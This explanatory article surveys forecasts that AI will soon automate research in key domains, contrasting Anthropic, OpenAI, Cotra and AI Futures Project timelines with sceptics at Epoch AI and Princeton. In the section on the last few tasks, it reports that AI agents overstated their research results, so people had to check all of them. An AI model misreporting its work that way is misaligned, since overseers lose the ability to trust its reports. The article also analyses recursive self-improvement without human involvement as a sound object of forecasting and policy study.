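# Expectations that AI will soon match or exceed human researchers in key domains

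## What is being predicted

Research and development covers all the work of producing new knowledge and technology, from choosing problems and having ideas to running experiments, building things and checking that they work. AI systems already do part of this work, most visibly in AI research. Some AI developers and forecasters expect them to do most or all of it within a few years, in fields where sudden progress could unsettle international security. Others think human researchers will stay necessary for much longer. The two groups disagree both about what will happen and about what would count as automated research.

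Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the clearest statement of the early view. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the research that large teams of first-rate people now do in "key domains". These are fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The sentence about early 2027 was still in the Roadmap after the update of 19 October 2026, when that date was only months away.

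The claim is hedged in several ways. Anthropic attaches no probability to "plausible", and someone who put the chance at one in ten could honestly use the word. "As soon as" gives the earliest date in a range. "Could" refers to what the systems would be able to do, whether or not any company hands its research over to them. The "or" matters most, because a laboratory that keeps all its staff but works far faster would fit the wording as well as one with no people in it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic means all four of its example fields or only some of them. The document's purpose matters too, because Anthropic goes on to list the security and monitoring work it expects to have mostly finished by that point, and a planner has good reason to prepare for the earliest serious date. But the claim is very strong in one respect, since the comparison is with large teams of the best researchers,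 a much higher bar than one average engineer.

### What research work consists of

For these predictions, AI research is the field whose tasks have been described best. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between research scientists and research engineers, as most leading companies do. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get a share of the compute (the computing power for training, running and experimenting on models). Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, look for bugs and efficiency gains, and collect data. Companies also have to raise money and buy chips, but few forecasts of automated research include those tasks.

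Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a much finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), with more than sixty tasks in six categories. The group rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person supervises. Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective. It also notes that some tasks exist only because humans do the research. For example, AI systems with other ways of passing on what they learn may never need to write a memo on the key takeaways. So even a complete list with perfect ratings would not show which tasks AI has to master before research can run without people.

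### Four measures that forecasts confuse

Forecasters and companies describe automated research using at least four different quantities. The share of tasks is the fraction of a task list, such as Epoch AI's, that an AI performs. Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster a whole field advances than it did in a stated earlier period. Replacement is how much progress would slow if the human researchers left, and full automation in this sense means that it would slow little or not at all.

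These measures can differ so widely that an enthusiast and a sceptic could give opposite but accurate accounts of the same laboratory. A hypothetical laboratory employs 100 researchers, and AI now performs 40 of its 50 kinds of task, so the share of tasks is 80%. Most of the 40 were quick jobs, however, and people still check the output, so a researcher now needs 20 hours for work that used to take 40, which is a researcher uplift of 2. A typical project used to take 40 weeks, half of them human work and half waiting for training runs on a fixed stock of chips. The human work now takes 10 weeks and the waiting still takes 20, so a project takes 30 weeks. If every laboratory in the field were like this one, the field would move 1.33 times as fast as before. If all 100 researchers left, the AI systems would keep launching runs, but they are poor at telling which results deserve a follow-up,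 and progress would fall by 90% within a few months.

Acceleration can also rise without help from AI, which further weakens it as evidence. If the same laboratory had never used AI and had instead bought enough chips to halve the waiting time, its projects would also last 30 weeks. An outsider who saw only the finished work could not tell the two cases apart.

Toner and colleagues apply "automated" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, up to and including full automation. That is reasonable for a workshop report, but it means that "automated AI research" can describe both the present and the most extreme forecast.

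### Anthropic's threshold and its factor of two

Anthropic uses the same phrase about key domains in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. There it marks a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger protections. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten the test for whether that threshold has been reached.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains the first attempt to define the threshold. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either twice the progress in what AI systems can do or twice the productivity of the people who build them. On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the doubling refers to aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

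The difference is large, as a worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) helps to show. In the example, compute grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains increase the effective scale of AI training by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic stops there, but the example can be extended. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. On these numbers, AI that sped up only algorithmic progress would have to triple its rate to double the overall rate. Doubling researchers' productivity might not even double the rate of algorithmic progress, since researchers would still have to wait for chips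 to run their experiments.

The current wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version on 2 December. It gives two ways to meet the threshold, both of which first appeared in April. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, automated research (rather than more staff or chips) plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Neither the share of tasks nor researcher uplift is enough to meet the threshold by itself.

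In July Anthropic changed the baseline for the doubling. In April it had compared the pace of progress only with its estimate of what the pace would have been without AI's help. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace but AI tools kept it at its old level, the April comparison would count that as a doubling, even though AI was improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because the gains from AI might just keep offsetting the slowdown. It therefore added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The threshold is meant to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build better ones, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

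The words "observes or expects" also allow a forecast to trigger the threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### Why AI research stands in for the other fields

Although the threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons, Anthropic for now evaluates its models only on AI research. One of its reasons is that AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than the other fields. The other is that automated AI research could improve AI so fast that the dangers in every other field would arrive soon afterwards.

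This is a modern form of an argument that the early computer scientist I. J. Good made in 1964. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

The practical reason is hard to dispute. The causal reason is itself a forecast, and crossing the threshold would not test it. A company could double the pace of AI progress while construction and physical trials kept work on reactors and robots at its old speed. A finding that Anthropic has crossed its threshold is therefore direct evidence about AI research, but it is evidence about the other key domains only if better AI quickly speeds up research there too.

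### Cotra's test: send the researchers home

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers only whether AI can replace human researchers. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and builds a scale around it.

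Cotra argues that in every major sector of the economy so far, removing the humans would reduce output to zero. Farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but the machines would stand still with nobody to work them. The lowest milestone, adequacy, comes when machines could keep producing at least some output by themselves. Next comes parity, when losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing all the people would. People may still be better at many important subtasks at that stage, so losing them could still slow the work badly. Supremacy is the point at which output would rise if the humans left, as is already true of chess, where a human partner only slows a computer down. Full automation, as defined by the 25% test, comes somewhat after parity.

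The losses from removing the people and from removing the machines need not add up to 100%. Modern farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machinery and all of it without farmers. Likewise, a laboratory that could not function without AI might still need its researchers.

In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had not yet reached adequacy, because teams of agents left to themselves would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra would not have been totally shocked to learn that the milestone had already passed. Nobody would notice when this happened, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

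Cotra applies the same three milestones to AI production, which includes the chip factories, their suppliers, the power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. In the full post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year.

Forecast dates depend heavily on the milestone chosen. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Cotra's median is early 2030 for research parity and mid 2032 for production parity, according to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about progress in software engineering from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The post's own medians are early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a wider version of production parity that also includes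 robotics, energy research and the ability to win wars. That wider version is much closer to Anthropic's list of key domains, and the post's median for it is more than three years later than its median for parity in AI research.

Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time until it arrives. Some changes make less difference. Redwood Research puts the chance of research parity by the end of 2028 at 30%, and the chance of full automation by then at 26%, on a strict test under which dismissing everyone slows progress by only about 5%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This is parity in only the engineering part of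 research, so a system could reach it with little talent for choosing experiments.

Gaps between medians also exaggerate the time between milestones. Redwood Research's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top human experts in every important field of remote research are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, its median for the time between the two is only about 1.75 years. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, pushing the medians for later milestones further back. So a forecaster with a median in the 2030s can still agree with Anthropic that early 2027 is plausible.

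## The case that research will be automated by about 2028

Several people who build AI or forecast its progress think research is more likely than not to be automated by about 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the clearest numbers in *Import AI 455*, a newsletter essay from May (Clark, 2026). He sees a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without such a system, these numbers imply a chance of about 43% (30 of the remaining 70 points) that one appears in 2028.

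The milestone is easier to meet than it may sound. A model that repeated a known training recipe and produced a slightly better model would arguably meet it, even if Anthropic's staff could have done it faster. Such a model could still fail Cotra's test, which depends on how much progress would slow without the staff. If no system meets the milestone by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods have some fundamental deficiency and that humans will have to invent a way past it. But a chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown could also cause a miss, so a miss would be weaker evidence of such a deficiency than Clark suggests.

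OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but has not published a probability of meeting that date. In September, it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was making strong progress towards the automated researcher. That system would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI still describes it as working under human supervision. Both dates come from a prediction that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made in the autumn of 2025, as The Information reported.

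The AI Futures Project has the earliest date. In November 2026, all the forecasters in its latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It resembles Cotra's parity, but compares AI with stronger human researchers. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

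They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI is said to speed up staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each gain in general AI ability | July or December 2027 |
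| Use a simple model in which better AI software keeps speeding up its own improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match today's estimated speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from the same recent figures about Anthropic. The forecasters were influenced most by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish what the model had got wrong, yet the February date comes from the same model with the badly fitting runs removed. When they also required the runs to match a smaller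 speed-up in May, the date moved later.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier before. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an AI takeoff in 2027 in *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid 2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

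In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI may be only one to two years from the point where one generation builds the next by itself. He also saw "a decent chance" of "powerful AI" within one to two years and a very strong chance of it in the next few. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

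Anthropic as a company sounds more cautious than its two co-founders. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic has described three scenarios and considers the most likely to be the one in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while humans keep control of model research. However, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a June post in which the company warned that each version of Claude could produce the next "without human involvement". The difference between the company and its co-founders may be partly one of wording, since people could stay in control of research that AI systems carry out almost entirely.

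### The argument

None of these forecasters sets out the whole case in exactly this form, but it has five steps:

1. The tasks that AI can complete have grown steadily longer and harder, and they will go on doing so.
2. Research contains many checkable tasks, whose results a program can score quickly, and developers can train models on these.
3. Once a model equals one good researcher, its developer can run many thousands of copies of it day and night.
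4. Developers have strong reasons to automate their own work first.
5. Automated AI research would then supply the abilities that other fields need.

### Longer tasks

Clark points to the growth in the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This "time horizon" rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Clark argues that AI can already handle many of researchers' tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, because they take a person only a few hours.

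Amodei's reason to expect further progress is scaling laws, the finding that models get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. Anthropic's founders were among the first to document this pattern. If it continues, Amodei argues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He concedes that this is not certain, but the pattern has held for about a decade. AI that writes code also helps developers build the next model sooner. By September, Amodei believed this feedback was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Clark likewise told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

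All this depends on the trend continuing and on task length being a good guide to research ability. A project that takes a year may be more than a long chain of one-day jobs, because a poor choice in the first month can waste the other eleven. The forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They add that people disagree strongly about whether growth in time horizons should itself speed up, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously.

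Their favourite alternative is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and successive doublings take the total speed-up to 2, 3, 5 and 9. The forecast date is when the total reaches the speed-up expected of an Automated Coder. This avoids the problem with time horizons, but somebody still has to decide how large that speed-up would be.

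### Work that a program can score

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The method suits tasks that a program can easily score, and AI research has plenty of them, such as making a training program run faster, which can be scored by timing it.

In one test, Anthropic gives a model the code for training a small language model on ordinary processors and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Clark notes that a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On CORE-Bench, where an AI system has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September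 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

PostTrainBench is closer to the everyday work of AI companies. An AI agent receives a small, partly trained model and must train it further to improve its score on a given test. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions of the same models that human teams had trained. AI was clearly behind, but the result still supports Clark's case if scores on this test rise as they did on the others.

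The harder part of research is deciding what to try, and nobody can tell whether the choice was good until much later. This step of the argument therefore requires either that skill on checkable tasks carries over to judgement or that AI research needs less judgement than people suppose. Clark mostly relies on the second. Clark says the field advances mainly by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again, while ideas such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, come along only occasionally. In May, Clark thought that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas but could improve itself without them, though more slowly. This limit is also why Clark's figure for 2027 is only 30%.

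The February 2027 date requires much more. In the typical run behind it, AI's research taste had matched that of a median researcher by September 2026. That month, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its coding agents wrote. This gives little support to the idea that AI had matched the median researcher, though it does not prove that AI lacks taste, since researchers may prefer to keep the interesting decisions for themselves.

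### From one researcher to thousands

A company that trains a model as capable as a brilliant researcher can run many copies of it. A person works perhaps 40 hours a week and a model can run for all 168, so 10,000 copies working at human speed would put in as many hours as 42,000 people. At ten times human speed, the low end of Amodei's range, they would match 420,000 people. Clark adds that AI systems are learning to manage one another, with one agent assigning work to several others, so the copies would not all need human managers.

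However, Amodei's estimate of millions of copies relies on reusing the computing resources that trained the model, and chips that are running copies cannot also train the next model or test the copies' ideas. The copies would also share the model's weaknesses, so if it is poor at spotting flawed experiments, 10,000 copies will run many of them.

Human attention could also limit the number of agents. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, over half of the successful tasks there that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. If each agent needed just 15 minutes of a person's time a day, someone working an eight-hour day could look after 32 agents, and 10,000 agents would need more than 300 people. That would still be a remarkable research group, but it could grow only as fast as the company found people to steer it. Eliminating those last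 15 minutes would remove that limit, which matters far more than the time saved.

### Why developers start with their own work

AI companies understand AI research better than any other job they might automate. They own the code and the chips, they have records of past experiments, and their staff can tell at once when a tool is useless. Each improvement also helps them build the next model. Clark treats the money going into automating AI research as evidence in itself, and mentions Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that raised $500 million for this purpose.

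OpenAI also gives a safety reason for building an automated AI researcher. Such a system could work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and on defences against dangerous AI, so even people who worry about AI have some reason to want one.

Companies may decide not to automate research even though they have reasons to. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and doubts that a rapid version is necessarily worth pursuing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues exclude a substantial slowdown from their forecast but urge companies to pause or slow down. If companies took that advice, the 2027 date could prove wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

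### Why other fields would follow

The expectation that automation will spread from AI research to other fields depends on AI models being general. Amodei sees the same rapid improvement in biology, finance and physics as in coding, so a company that automated AI research would expect its next models to be better at all of them. Lifland and colleagues think there may be little delay, and put the chance of AI that beats experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35–65%. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses" to be able to work on physical technologies too, and to speed up the development of robots that could act for it.

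Amodei has worked the idea out for biology, where he imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, designing experiments and directing lab robots or human assistants to carry them out. He guesses that this would make the most important discoveries come at least ten times as fast, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

Amodei claims that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He gives several reasons to think more talented researchers would produce more of them. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many could have been made years earlier. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune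 system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. The projects were often small and unfashionable, so money was not the main obstacle. Most do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

These are good reasons to think that biology has missed opportunities, but they are weaker support for a factor of ten. Repeated success can also come from good equipment and funding, and CRISPR looks obvious now partly because people have forgotten the other oddities found in bacteria that led to nothing useful. Amodei acknowledges that he is guessing, and says the resulting list of likely cures is not "based on any rigorous methodology".

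Amodei also rejects the idea that intelligence could transform the world in days. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems would remain hard to predict, and laws and institutions change slowly. For these reasons, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in biology in one year, but is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years if enough work can run in parallel. Clark also expects the physical world to slow progress, and gives drug trials as an example.

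Amodei thinks the delay from human trials is smaller than it seems. Trials take long largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators can approve a very effective treatment quickly, as they did within nine months for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. If better drugs could get through trials in about a year, and researchers needed only a few attempts, the trials would fit into five to ten years. This argument applies best to treatments with large, quick effects. Amodei acknowledges that drugs against ageing are harder to test because ageing takes decades.

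In Amodei's 2024 essay, the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. If that happened in 2028, the compressed century of biology would end between 2033 and 2038. By September 2026, Amodei was counting from the present and thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Energy could take longer even by Amodei's reasoning, since the essay cites nuclear power as an example of a technology that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back.

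## Two cases that human researchers will be needed for longer

People who think human researchers will be needed for longer rarely rule out an early date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from late November, the former Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this gap is not huge, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

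Some researchers, including several at Epoch AI, think AI will take over most research tasks long before it can do the last few. Others, led by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think that experiments, institutions and the slow spread of new technology limit how fast most research can go, however clever the researchers are.

### The last few tasks

For *Automation of AI R&D*, a report published in August 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about their work. They thought AI would take over engineering more easily than coming up with ideas, and they saw reasoning, novelty and reliability as the obstacles. Most of them also predicted that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly without being able to replace them.

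AI could do most of the work in a research project and the project could still need a human researcher. Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 weeks: 19 for coding, running and analysing experiments, and one for choosing the problem, judging unclear results and noticing when a result is wrong. If AI cuts the 19 weeks to one, the project takes two weeks and moves ten times as fast. AI now does 95% of the original work, but the researcher's week is half of the project, and even an infinitely fast AI could not get the total below one week. Without the researcher, the AI might spend its week on the wrong problem or report a false result.

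Some evidence fits this picture. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares improvements that humans and AI systems have made to AI software. Muon, a training method that human researchers developed in 2024, cut the training time for a small language model in a public contest from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An AI system called TTT-Discover made a piece of code from AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

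Owen still thinks people are necessary. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) concluded that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". Owen and Bye had asked AI agents to invent a training method, and the agents' attempts fell well short of a human invention. The agents also overstated their results, so people had to check all of them, which reduces the time that AI saves. But Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and they plan to repeat the test.

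In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Anson Ho, also at Epoch AI, tested AI on some of his own tasks, such as rebuilding the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The result had to be good enough that Ho would want to use it. AI failed every task in that February test. Ho expected it to succeed by the end of the decade but did not expect to lose his job by early 2029, since a job is more than a few sample tasks.

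*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that by October the best models scored 65% on a wider set of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. This score can't be compared directly with Ho's earlier result of zero, because Ho asked whether the finished product was usable, while the later test gave marks for each requirement. A research plan that meets two thirds of the requirements may still be useless if it leaves out the reason for doing the project.

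### A list of what AI researchers do

If the last tasks matter most, forecasters need to know what those tasks are. At present, forecasters mostly extend trends in things that are easy to measure, such as compute or time horizons. Epoch AI calls this "streetlighting", after the person who looks for lost keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. For example, a test of whether AI can fine-tune a small model is weak evidence of whether it can coordinate five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

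Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a US database that divides about 1,000 jobs into tasks. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything these scientists do. Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Ho therefore limited their own list of tasks to AI research, where they could divide the work much more finely.

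The six categories follow the research cycle, and each has its own inputs and outputs. The "Run" category, for example, might take a benchmark and its supporting software as inputs and produce final results. It covers monitoring training runs and fixing failures, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Each of these areas is a list of tasks. Denain and colleagues split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They tried to be especially precise about tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree most about those.

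Repeated ratings would show which tasks AI has taken over and which have not changed. Companies could improve on Epoch AI's subjective scores by surveying their researchers about each task or sorting their records of AI use by task. This detail would be useful because AI helps with some tasks more than others. In November OpenAI reported that its coding agents were speeding up AI research but still performed unevenly. A forecast that treated all engineering as equally easy could miss such differences.

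Epoch AI accepts that if AI systems improved AI in ways that do not resemble human research, a list based on human work would miss this completely. The list could also make AI look closer to replacing people than it is. In a note on Anthropic's chart of its own automation, Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. Humans would keep the "interstitial tasks" in between, which are essential but hard to write down. If so, every item on the list could reach the top rating while research still depended on people.

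### Why those tasks might not hold out

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was until recently much closer to the sceptics. For a year and a half he had argued that AI models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where results can be checked had changed his mind.

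In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He expects AI to master AI research first, and the resulting progress to produce the abilities it lacks for other jobs. This is a good answer to the objection that AI still fails at ordinary office work, but it assumes that skill at proofs carries over to choosing experiments, which Owen's interviewees doubted.

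*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Epoch AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two more reasons to expect AI research to be automated relatively early. The first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where human salaries are highest. Research skill also depends strongly on general cognitive ability, which is what developers are improving. The salary argument explains where companies would want to use AI, but not whether AI could do the hardest parts of the work.

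There is also some evidence that AI does not usually improve suddenly on a few tasks while others lag. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge AI's performance on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. In over 17,000 evaluations, they found little sign of sudden surges on small groups of tasks. If research is similar, AI's skill at choosing problems could catch up with its coding fairly soon. But the study covers text-based work in general, and a typical office task gives quicker feedback than a research programme.

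In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that, besides the doubled pace, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it seems. In the made-up project, the researcher's week is only a tenth of the total when the work goes twice as fast, so few people would notice it as a bottleneck, but it would take up half the project at ten times the old speed.

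The sceptics' view can be tested with the same arithmetic. If AI can't take over the last tasks, people should spend a growing share of project time choosing problems and checking results as research speeds up. If that share stayed flat or fell while progress kept accelerating, AI would be taking over those tasks too. It would be even stronger evidence against the sceptics if a company let agents choose and judge a whole line of research and the results held up months later.

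New data may not settle the argument. Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues described held different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. And even Epoch AI thinks an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, so evidence that people are still needed would not rule one out.

### Research that waits for the world

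In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of technology, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. Their later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), clarifies that "normal" does not mean mundane. They expect AI to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but over decades.

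Narayanan gave the current version in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). First, developers improve the models. Then companies build products, some people start using them, and finally whole organisations rearrange their work around the technology. The last stage is the slowest. When factory owners first got electricity, they tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to learn to put power where it was needed and to rebuild factories around the assembly line, with new training and labour laws. Narayanan thinks this last stage has barely started for AI, even in software.

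In many fields, real-world testing slows research long before anyone adopts the result. A new medical treatment often needs trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and computation cannot replace them. Amodei expects better drugs to need shorter trials, but the trials would still determine the timetable. Narayanan adds that some problems, such as predicting the weather precisely a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can overcome, and that people are already close to the limit on a surprising number of them.

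Economists describe this kind of work as having weak links, meaning that one bad part ruins the whole, however good the others are. Michael Kremer named his "O-ring" theory of production after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Research outside software often needs an idea, equipment, an experiment, a trial, official approval and someone willing to use the result. Extra ideas help little if they are all held up by the same trial. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole goes slightly less than twice as fast.

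People often discover bottlenecks only when they reach them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that few people realised how much AI progress would depend on good training environments for reinforcement learning, or on power for data centres, until developers needed them. So a forecaster who finds no bottleneck today may be missing one that developers haven't reached yet. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that their well-known position could influence their research, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them.

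Even AI research has to wait for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI companies use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and only 10% for experiments. It argues that copies of an AI researcher would take chips away from those experiments, so a company should run none unless the copies had better ideas than the best human researcher. That is too strong, because a copy might save more compute than it uses by finding a bug before a large run. Still, competition for chips is a reason that 10,000 more researchers of ordinary talent might add much less than you'd expect from their number.

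Software offers an early test of the general argument. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI reduced coding time to zero, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, according to Narayanan's note on Anthropic. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off.

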